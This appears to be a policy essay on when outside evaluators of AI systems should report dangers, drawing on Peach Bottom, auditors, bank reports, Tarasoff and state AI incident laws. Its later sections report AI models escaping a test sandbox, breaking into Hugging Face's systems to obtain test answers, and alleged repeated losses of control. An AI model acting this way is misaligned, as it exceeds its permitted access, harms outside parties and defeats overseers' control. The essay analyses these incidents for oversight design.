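Peach Bottom is a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran in the 1980s. The fullest account of what went wrong there is a letter of 11 January 1988 from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to a committee of the company's board. The company sent the letter to the NRC with a covering letter from one of its senior executives (Austin, 1988). Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had given plenty of warning, but he attached INPO's notes and letters from the time.

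In December 1984, INPO's team found clear evidence that the plant's performance was declining. At the exit meeting in January, the team warned the chief executive and chief operating officer about low standards and a lack of accountability. Managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront people who did poor work. The plant's managers also believed their superiors might overrule them if they enforced high standards.

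INPO returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and found many of the same problems. Pate wrote to the chief executive on 3 January 1986 that standards at Peach Bottom were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a 5, its lowest rating. The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter about it.

That March, operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power. In April Pate met the two top executives privately to discuss the incident and the operators' lack of training on similar events at other plants. A small INPO team visited the same month to check on progress, and in May Pate sent the team's concerns to the chief executive. By autumn INPO thought some areas had improved and raised the rating to 4, but it still attributed many incidents to poor guidance and supervision of the operators.

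In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented the outsiders. The engineers told management what was going on in the control room, and when this achieved nothing, they told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

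The company investigated, and in May it told INPO that essentially all the control room operators faced allegations of sleeping or inattention at some point in the preceding months. INPO later heard that the misconduct was worse than the company had admitted, and in December it asked to see the investigation records. The company refused. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and insisted that INPO, as a safety organisation, had "an inherent right to know the relevant facts". After a long argument, the company let one INPO manager read the papers at its headquarters.

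The papers made a stack about seven inches high and included no written analysis or conclusions. Witnesses described operators playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls. At least one witness reported an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

The dispute over these papers shows a problem with the 1988 agreement's requirement to confirm information before releasing it. INPO needed the company's records to find out how bad things had been, and the company could refuse to provide them. Under a rule that applies only to confirmed findings, a source can prevent a custodian from reporting findings by refusing access to the evidence needed to confirm them. An AI evaluator whose access depends on a contract would be in the same position as INPO. A better rule would treat an unjustified refusal as a reason to escalate.

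The company also gave the NRC an explanation that INPO thought was wrong. On 28 August 1987, Pate told the board's committee that the underlying problems were in how the company managed its nuclear plants, and that its recovery plan would not change this. At a public meeting on 14 September, the company still gave the NRC the impression that the trouble was mainly at the plant, but the NRC did not accept this. INPO inspected Peach Bottom again that month and returned it to the lowest rating.

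Pate's letter of January 1988 set out the whole history and blamed the company's leadership. He said he was separately asking the chief executive to give or show the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, including at least the NRC's chairman, its senior staff official and the head of its regional office. The company sent the letter to the regional office on 29 January. In the covering letter, Austin accepted that management was fully responsible for failing to correct the plant's problems, but said he thought Pate had raised "no new substantive issues".

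### Would telling the NRC have helped?

INPO pressed the company's top executives in private for more than two years without success. This approach had little chance of working because it relied on the people INPO thought were causing the trouble. They could resent INPO's criticism, reorganise a department or dispute the findings, and INPO had no power to close the plant. If INPO had been required to alert the NRC whenever a plant received the lowest rating, the NRC would have had a warning in January 1986. It would have had one a year earlier if the requirement had covered the findings of December 1984.

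This argument is weakened by the fact that the NRC had already seen much of the problem for itself. In June 1986 it issued an assessment of Peach Bottom covering the ten months through January. It found that managers were defensive and had not been effective in improving operations, and it described "sloppy work practices and a sense of complacency." The NRC's senior staff official asked the company's chief executive to come to Washington, and in November the NRC's chairman met him privately. By then the NRC held much the same opinion of the company as INPO did. It had the power to shut the plant but let it run for nine months after the assessment.

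INPO's findings might still have made a difference. Two independent inspectors who reach the same conclusion are harder to ignore than one, and the NRC might have acted faster if it had known that the company had been hearing these criticisms since January 1985. But the NRC closed Peach Bottom because of eyewitness reports that operators were sleeping, not because of the general evidence of bad management that both inspectors had. INPO's letters from before the shutdown contain no sign that it knew about the sleeping. In November 1986, it had just raised the plant's rating.

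The six engineers knew about the problem because they were there on every shift. They tried the company first and went to the government when it did nothing. The evaluator who knows of an unfixed flaw in the AI monitoring might want to do the same. Peach Bottom is therefore at least as good an argument for protecting contractors who report a danger as for imposing a duty on INPO. California's AI law does not protect those contractors.

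Pate reached the NRC by asking the company to pass on his letter and naming the officials who should see it, so INPO did not have to break its promise of confidentiality. The company complied within 18 days, but it had strong reasons to: the NRC had already closed its plant, its board was getting copies of the letter, and INPO was planning another evaluation before the restart. In January 1986, with the reactors running and the executives on the defensive, the company might well have refused. Pate's method is worth copying, but a rule for AI evaluators could add a deadline, after which the evaluator may send the letter itself.

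### INPO in 2026

Camacho reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Researchers at MIT modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is encouraging evidence about INPO as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from confidentiality rather than from good inspections or pressure from other companies.

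INPO membership is voluntary, and many of the companies now designing reactors have never built one. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors in April 2026, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join as early as this year. INPO had 11 suppliers in the programme and had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more. Many of the new companies are years from generating electricity, and some may join once they need insurance, because insurers consider INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

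A company that stayed out of INPO would still have to report to the NRC. But NRC inspectors could not compare what it told them with an INPO report, and no INPO team would press its executives to do better than the rules require.

The NRC also plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has defended the cuts by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Aalo Atomics, one of the companies in the pilot programme, has said it needs to better understand how the NRC will oversee small reactors before it commits fully to INPO's framework.

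## Auditors, banks and therapists: private holders with a legal duty to tell

In 1988 INPO's president reached the nuclear regulator by asking a plant's owner to pass on his letter, which the owner could have refused to do. A company auditor in the United States doesn't depend on the client's agreement. If the client breaks the law and won't put things right, the auditor must make sure the regulator finds out. Banks must report customers whose transactions look suspicious, and in many states a therapist must act when a patient threatens to kill someone.

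Auditors filed 29 reports in roughly the first seven years of their reporting duty, while banks and other financial firms now file 4.8 million a year.

### How an auditor reaches the regulator

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out what an auditor must do on discovering that a client may have broken the law. The recipient is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) describes four steps:

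1. The auditor tells the appropriate level of management as soon as possible, and makes sure that the board or its audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) is adequately informed.
2. If management does not deal with a serious problem, the auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board or the committee.
3. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC, and must send the auditor a copy of the notice.
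4. If the copy does not arrive in that time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC.

Suppose an auditor discovers that a software company has recorded $40 million of sales that never took place. The finance director promises to look into it but does nothing. If the auditor reports to the board on Monday, the board must notify the SEC by Tuesday. If the auditor has not received a copy of that notice by the end of Tuesday, it must write to the SEC by Wednesday, even if it resigns.

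The company therefore gets the chance to report itself, and the auditor reports to the government only if the company refuses. The copy of the notice is useful because the auditor doesn't have to take the company's word that it has reported.

The duty is narrow, however. Under the U.S. Code's *Audit requirements*, the auditor goes to the board only when management has failed to take timely and appropriate action and the board has not made it do so. The auditor must also expect the failure to justify resigning or departing from the standard audit opinion. Finally, the illegal act must have a material effect on the company's accounts, meaning one large enough to matter to investors. A factory's illegal poisoning of a stream might never meet this last condition if the likely fine was small.

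Under Section 10A, the SEC's chief accountant receives the reports and forwards them to the division that investigates and prosecutes companies. The SEC keeps the reports from the public to help its own enforcement work. Section 10A contains no promise like the one aviation regulators make to pilots.

### Why auditors filed so few reports

GAO counted six reports by December 1999 and 29 by 15 May 2003, or about four a year. Outsiders cannot easily update the count because the reports aren't public.

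Most of the reports the SEC did receive were useful. It had taken action against eight of the 29 companies and was still investigating ten. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company was tiny, had gone out of business, or had corrected the problem after talking to the SEC.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants regards the low number of reports as a success. It told GAO that in most cases managers or directors fix the problem once the auditor raises it, so the auditor has nothing to report. If so, the threat of a report pushes companies to fix problems themselves. According to GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A*, SEC officials accepted this as one possible reason but thought auditors might also be deciding that they did not have to report, which the institute disputed.

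The number of reports cannot settle this argument, because a low number could mean either that companies fixed their problems or that auditors ignored them. A better test is to examine frauds that the SEC discovered by other means and check what the auditor knew. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, about one for every four reports it received. Six had settled, and in five of those the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years. There were probably more failures to report, since the SEC can only pursue the ones it discovers.

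The SEC also handled about 600 enforcement cases in a single year, close to 140 of which involved accounting or auditing, compared with 29 auditors' reports in seven years. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since an auditor who has missed a fraud has nothing to report. But deterrence seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Auditors have a reason to stay quiet because their clients pay them. They also have a say in whether the duty to report applies, since an auditor can decide that an illegal act was not material or that management's half-hearted remedy was good enough. An AI evaluator who hopes to be invited back would face the same temptation, and she could easily give in to it if she had to report only when she judged the company's response "inadequate".

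American law makes it awkward for a company to dismiss a troublesome auditor. At the time of GAO's report, a company had five business days to tell the SEC that its auditor had left, and had to disclose any recent disagreements between them. The SEC received about 2,800 of these notices in the 2002 fiscal year, roughly half of them because the audit firm Arthur Andersen had stopped auditing public companies. A similar requirement for AI companies would make it harder for them to quietly drop an evaluator who had asked an inconvenient question.

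The penalty for silence also depends on enforcement. *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC and the audit regulator, the PCAOB, began 39 actions against auditors that year, down from 58 in 2024. These actions cover every kind of misconduct, so they don't show whether auditors are reporting their clients less often. The PCAOB is considering new work on fraud and clients' lawbreaking, according to the auditors' trade body, CAQ (2026).

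### Banks and their 4.8 million reports

A bank that suspects a transaction involves crime must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. It generally has 30 days to file after noticing the suspicious facts. One common sign is a series of cash deposits just under $10,000, because banks must report cash transactions above that amount even when nothing seems suspicious.

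Unlike an auditor, the bank must not tell the customer about the report. American regulators relaxed this rule a little in September 2026. A bank may discuss the suspicious facts with the customer as long as it does not reveal that a report exists (Sanneh, 2026, *Agencies clarify banks may contact customers tied to SARs*).

An auditor warns the client because the client can correct its accounts, whereas a bank keeps its suspicions from the customer because a money launderer who was warned would move the money. An AI evaluator would normally want to warn the developer, since only the developer can repair its own monitoring. Secrecy would suit the rarer case in which the evaluator suspects that the developer is deceiving her and might destroy the evidence.

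According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), financial firms filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, or about 13,000 a day. No agency could investigate them all, and few investigations start with one. At the criminal investigation arm of the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, about one new case in ten began with a suspicious activity report.

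Yet in 88.6% of the cases the tax investigators opened, a bank or other business had already filed some kind of report connected with the main suspect. Government users searched FinCEN's records almost 64 million times during the year. The reports seem to be more useful for looking up people investigators have already identified than for alerting them to new suspects. A searchable archive helps when the suspect could be any of millions of people, but officials already know the names of the handful of leading AI developers, so they would need the reports to alert them to problems.

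### Crying wolf, with a hundred transfers

Reports stop working as warnings if there are too many of them. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents a mathematical model of how this happens. In the model, the government fines a bank for failing to report a transfer that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an honest customer. If the fine is too high, the bank will report everything.

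The following example applies his formulas to invented numbers. A bank handles 100 transfers, ten of which are money laundering. It checks each one, and its check is right 90% of the time, so it flags nine of the ten laundering transfers and nine of the 90 honest ones. If the bank reports only these 18 transfers, half of its reports are correct. Only one laundering transfer remains among the 82 it did not flag.

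The government then decides how hard to investigate each transfer. Suppose it puts more effort into the likelier cases, so that its chance of uncovering the truth about a transfer equals the chance that the transfer is laundering. That chance is one in two for a reported transfer and one in 82 for an unreported one. On average, the government catches about four and a half of the ten launderers.

The bank must also decide whether to report a transfer that it did not flag. Filing a report costs $100 of staff time. If the bank doesn't file, it is fined only if the transfer is laundering (a one in 82 chance) and the government discovers this (a further one in 82 chance), so the chance of a fine is one in 6,724. With a fine of $500,000, not reporting costs the bank about $74 on average, which is less than the cost of filing, so it does not report. With a fine of $1 million, the average cost of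 not reporting rises to about $149, so the bank files the report. The other 81 unflagged transfers look the same to the bank, so it reports them too.

The government now has 100 reports and can't tell which 18 the bank found suspicious. Each report has a one in ten chance of involving laundering, so the government investigates each just hard enough to have a one in ten chance of uncovering the truth. It catches one launderer out of ten, the same number it would have caught without the reports, which cost the bank $10,000 to file.

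In this example, the bank starts to report everything once the fine passes $672,400. If checking a transfer costs $10, a fine below about $25,500 makes it cheaper for the bank not to check. The government has to choose a fine between these limits.

Takáts suggests lower fines, or a fee for each report. A fee of $100 would double the cost of filing and raise the upper limit to about $1.34 million. He also concludes that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government will investigate a more harmful crime harder, which makes silence riskier for the bank even if the fine stays the same. If laundering became 50% more harmful, the upper limit in the example would drop to about $448,000. Legislators will find this hard to accept, since their instinct is to punish the gravest dangers most heavily.

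American data up to 2004 fit the model. Takáts reports that FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors may have brought fewer cases for other reasons, such as the shift of attention to terrorism after September 2001, and Takáts calls the evidence scattered.

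Evidence from Italy is more encouraging about enforcement. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the extra reports were not all low-quality. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that moderate pressure improves reporting. The pressure on Italian banks may have been too low to make them report indiscriminately.

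American officials now think the country's banks report too much. In a release by FinCEN (2025), the Treasury official John Hurley said that reports should give law enforcement useful information instead of "overwhelming the system with noise". Guidance published that month by NCUA (2025), the regulator of credit unions, confirmed that a bank which has filed a report need not separately review whether the suspicious activity has continued. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader overhaul of banks' anti-laundering programmes that would judge them more on results. The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. Banks still have good reason to be nervous, because FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on just three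 firms in fiscal 2025.

The model fits AI evaluators less well than it fits banks. Takáts assumes that a bank cannot explain all the reasons for its suspicion on a short form, and that nobody can later reconstruct what it knew. An evaluator who has spent three weeks at one company can write a hundred pages about it and rank her findings by seriousness. She can also keep her logs, so an official could later check whether her judgement was reasonable. Even so, if the law fined evaluators for every danger they failed to mention, they would presumably mention everything, and a serious problem, such as a hole in the monitoring, might be hard to find among the minor ones.

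### A murder in Berkeley

In the summer of 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital, that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar so that he could be committed to a mental hospital. The officers picked him up, decided that he was rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then ordered the staff to take no further steps to detain him. Poddar stopped coming to therapy. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

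In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a suit brought by the parents of a woman killed by a therapy patient, California's Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the court wrote. Depending on the circumstances, therapists might have to warn the victim, call the police or take other steps.

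Moore had told the police, so a law that required only a report to them would not have saved Tarasoff. The same problem arose at Peach Bottom, where the nuclear regulator knew about the bad management for months and let the plant run. An AI evaluator's report could fail in the same way if it went to an office that could not act on it.

The court also extended the duty to therapists who fail to recognise a danger they should have recognised by the standards of the profession, so one who honestly misjudges a patient may have to pay damages. This creates an incentive uncomfortably close to the one in Takáts's model. A worried therapist can protect herself by warning people about patients who are probably harmless, and most of the harm falls on those patients.

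California's legislature narrowed the rule in 1985. A therapist there is liable for failing to warn or protect only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police meets this duty. This rule is much easier to follow because a therapist usually knows whether she has heard a threat, while violence is very hard to predict.

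Many other states impose a duty on therapists, by statute or court decision, while some only permit them to speak. Texas allows a therapist to tell medical staff or the police about a patient who is likely to hurt someone but does not require it, and in 1999 the state's Supreme Court refused to create a duty to warn the victim.

### Did the duty to warn cost lives?

William Clark, one of the judges who dissented in *Tarasoff*, predicted that the duty would lead patients to hide their violent thoughts or avoid therapy, and that more of them would go on to hurt people. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), using the fact that states adopted different laws at different times. He compared changes in homicide rates in states that adopted mandatory laws with changes elsewhere, so that lasting differences in how violent states were would not distort the result.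 He estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by 5%.

If that is right, a law meant to save lives has caused many deaths. But 5% seems too large. In a country with 20,000 homicides a year, mandatory laws everywhere would cause about 1,000 of them. The killers would have to be people whom therapy would have stopped, but who avoided it or spoke less frankly because of the law, or whose therapists found them frightening and turned them away for fear of a lawsuit. It is hard to believe that there are so many such people.

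The design has other weaknesses. Homicide statistics do not record whether the killer avoided therapy, so Edwards could not observe whether the laws led killers to avoid it. States also did not adopt their laws at random, and a legislature may well act after a notorious killing or when violence is already rising. American homicide rates rose and fell steeply in these decades, at different times in different places, and in a comparison of states such changes can look like the effect of a law. Finally, therapists in states that only permit disclosure may believe they have a duty to disclose, which would make the comparison understate any real effect.

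Edwards's result is still a reason to take Clark's prediction seriously, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many deaths a duty to warn causes. It is also of little use for estimating the size of any effect on AI companies, because a patient can keep a violent thought to himself without consequences, whereas a company that shuts out evaluators may have to explain why to its customers, insurers or the White House.

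### Lawyers may speak, but need not

Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, which most states have adopted in some form, allows but does not require a lawyer to reveal a client's confidences to the extent she reasonably believes necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". Some states are stricter, and Illinois requires lawyers to disclose such information.

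Until 2002 the model rule let a lawyer break confidence only to prevent a crime by the client that was likely to cause imminent death or serious injury. The present version no longer requires that the client commit a crime or that the harm be imminent. The official commentary gives the example of a client who accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may warn the authorities if there is a present and substantial risk that people who drink the water will become seriously ill, even if this would take years. She may reveal only what is needed to remove the danger, so she can tell the town about the waste but not about the client's unrelated tax problems.

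The same limit is sensible for AI evaluators. An evaluator who warns a government about a gap in a company's monitoring has to describe the gap, but she doesn't have to hand over everything else she saw.

The lawyer alone must decide whether to break a client's confidence, knowing that she is always safe if she stays silent. An evaluator whose contract allowed but did not require her to approach a government would face the same choice.

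### Penalties for silence and protection from suit

Auditors and banks both risk penalties if they fail to make the reports the law requires, yet auditors have filed very few and banks file millions. A bank needs only a suspicion, usually about one customer among many, and the customer never learns of the report. An auditor has to conclude that a paying client has probably broken the law and refused to correct it, and the client will know who reported it. Making reports compulsory evidently matters less than what triggers them and how much the person filing stands to lose.

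An AI evaluator resembles the auditor in most of these respects, so too few reports are probably a greater danger than too many. This is a reason to penalise evaluators who recognise a serious danger and conceal it. The penalty should not apply to those who honestly fail to see the danger, or evaluators would have to report every doubt to protect themselves, as banks do.

An evaluator also needs protection when she reports and turns out to be wrong. Section 10A bars private lawsuits against an auditor over any finding or conclusion in its report to the SEC. A federal statute similarly protects banks from lawsuits by customers they report, but federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have suspected a crime in good faith. The court in *Lopez v. First Union* (1997) held that it must, while the court in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999) found no such condition in the statute.

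A good-faith condition seems fair because it denies protection to a bank manager who invents a suspicion about a rival. But it also lets the customer dispute the bank's good faith in court, and defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a bank that wins. METR is a nonprofit, and the companies it evaluates could afford to sue it for years. An AI rule could presume good faith and let a case proceed only if the company already had specific evidence that the evaluator had lied.

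Even with immunity, the evaluator would have to decide when to speak, and most of these professions' reporting triggers would not cover the gap in the monitoring. Section 10A requires a breach of the law, and the gap may not be one. No agent has threatened an identifiable victim, and nobody could call a death reasonably certain. Only the banks' standard, a suspicion that something is wrong, would clearly cover the gap, and that standard produces 13,000 reports a day.

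## Which AI events should trigger a report

Banks must report any suspicion, which is a very broad trigger, while the first state laws on advanced AI set very narrow ones. California, New York and Illinois list four events that a developer must report, and three of them count only once they have done harm. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, it was unclear whether the incident counted as one of these events. A custodian needs an earlier trigger, and the best candidate is the failure of a safeguard that the developer has said it relies on, since an evaluator can often confirm this before anyone gets hurt.

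### Four events in three states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 bind developers rather than custodians, but they are the nearest thing to an agreed list of triggers. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces California's definition of a "critical safety incident", which matches those in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers four events:

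- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

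A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

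If companies must report only events that injure someone, the duty to report can arise too late for them to act on it. Suppose spies copy the weights of a company's best model, and the company discovers the theft the next day. Nobody has been hurt, so the company does not have to tell the government. If the spies use the model a year later to plan an attack that kills people, the theft becomes reportable, but the company probably does not know that its model was involved.

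The states set different deadlines, according to the Illinois act, Counsel Stack's copy of California's reporting rules and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
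| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same | The same |

California's law has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. When the reporting deadline starts to run may matter more than how long it is. A company in California could spend a month deciding whether a model had deceived anyone, and argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts to run once the company has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

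The 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. If a model is about to cause a disaster but has not yet injured anyone or deceived its developer, neither deadline applies.

### The European duty

The European Union's AI Act similarly requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

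Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that these categories also require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. They consider the rights category unworkable as it stands, because before a company could apply it, someone would have to list all the relevant obligations, define a breach of each, and work out what a breach would look like in the company's data.

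Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The cybersecurity category expressly includes the theft of model weights. In that respect it is a better trigger than the American one, which depends on what the thief does afterward.

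### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Without being told to, the models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

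Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had shut the attack down days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the incident with the state definitions and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. That left only the deception category, which requires an incident to meet several elements at once.

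For the incident to require a report, the models had to have used deception against OpenAI. They tried to pass its test with stolen information after getting round its restrictions, which looks like cheating. But getting round restrictions is not in itself deception. The models may have been using every available means to solve the task, and it was not clear from public accounts at the time whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

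The deception also had to occur outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading seems right. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking on a set task in a controlled environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

Finally, the incident had to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to satisfy, because the incident caused limited financial damage and no injuries, which falls far short of mass casualties. They may be too lenient toward OpenAI, since the law's list of routes to catastrophe includes an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control, and this incident involved both. A court could reasonably decide that by doing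 these things on a small scale, the model showed that it might do them on a large one.

The uncertainty is a serious fault in the law whichever reading is correct. The developer decides first whether an event qualifies, and it will often prefer that it doesn't. The developer may also need a long investigation to establish whether a model was being deceptive, even though reports are meant to let the government ask such questions. Even a compulsory report would have revealed little, because the law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

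The gap in the law did limited damage in this case. OpenAI published an account of the incident, and KQED reports that a spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long. If an escape affects no other company, there is no outside victim to announce it. OpenAI did voluntarily disclose one lesser escape that month, in which an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted on the software site GitHub.

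There may have been many more incidents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that the company ignored signs of an escape in the weeks before the break-in and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and that every major AI company faces it. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the figure is roughly right, California learned of dozens of escapes by investigating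 after one had already made the news, even though it had a reporting law in force.

### The list New York gave up

New York's legislature first passed a much broader list. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes it. A developer would have had to report any of the following if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request
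- the theft, escape or accidental release of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control
- unauthorised use of a model

The Hugging Face break-in would very probably have qualified, since the models acted on their own and the controls on them failed. The evaluator's gap in the monitoring might also have qualified, as a critical failure of a control. Her company could have argued that a control has not failed until an agent gets past it, but it would have had to defend that argument to the state. Under the present definition, the question doesn't arise. An amending bill published by the New York State Senate later replaced the whole article, and the version that takes effect in January has California's four events.

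Arnold and Llerena would go further than the original New York text. They want an event to be reported if it would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. An event might do so because it was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. They argue that the trigger can be broad if the report is short, and that lawmakers should use narrow triggers only for more burdensome disclosures.

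This principle works well for developers, who lose little by filing a paragraph about their own mishap, but less well for custodians. The main harm from a custodian's report is the broken confidence, which is much the same whether the report is one paragraph long or a hundred pages. A custodian's trigger should therefore be narrower than a developer's, though it could still be much broader than the four events.

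### Waiting for harm

A trigger based on harm rarely fires wrongly, and the victims can often observe it themselves. It is also the latest possible warning.

A reporting trigger can fail even after harm has occurred, because the people who see the damage may not know that AI was involved. Hugging Face knew about the break-in but not whose models were responsible, while OpenAI had run the test but had not connected it to the break-in. Gomez and colleagues describe the same problem with weapons. A developer may see a model help someone build one without learning whether the person succeeded, and the police may find the weapon without seeing the conversation. Neither has enough information to know that a reportable incident has occurred.

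Custodians can add little here, because an evaluator who spends three weeks at a company is unlikely to be the first to learn of a death.

### Reaching a dangerous capability

Many developers decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. A rule could require a report when a model reaches one of these abilities. Outside evaluators are well placed to notice, since much of their work is measuring them. Such a report would also give the government early warning, often before the model's release.

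A trigger based on what a model can do requires a report even when no one is in danger. A model may have a dangerous ability that good safeguards prevent people from using. And if the leading models all cross the same threshold within a year or so, the government will learn almost nothing from the tenth report that it did not learn from the first.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework would produce far fewer false alarms because it takes safeguards into account. The company says it aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. But it does not promise to do so, and it judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. An evaluator who disagreed with that judgment could not invoke the framework.

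Companies can also rewrite commitments of this kind. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. Promises to notify an official might last longer, because pausing development is a much greater burden. OpenAI has moved towards more disclosure since July and told reporters that it has created a framework for identifying and disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models, but it can amend that framework at any time. A custodian's rule that referred to a developer's own thresholds would have to use the version in force when the evaluation began.

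### A safety claim that turns out to be false

A developer could instead have to report when it learns that one of its claims about a model's safety is wrong. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a powerful model. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer would have to tell a government agency about any event that weakens a claim in the case, immediately if possible and within 24 hours at most.

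Suppose a company claims its model cannot meaningfully help a technically trained person with no hacking experience attack the electricity grid. As evidence, it cites a study in which such people did no better with the model than without it. After the release, the company catches a user getting useful help from the model with this kind of attack. The company must report this because its claim is false, even though the grid is still working and the user may never attempt the attack.

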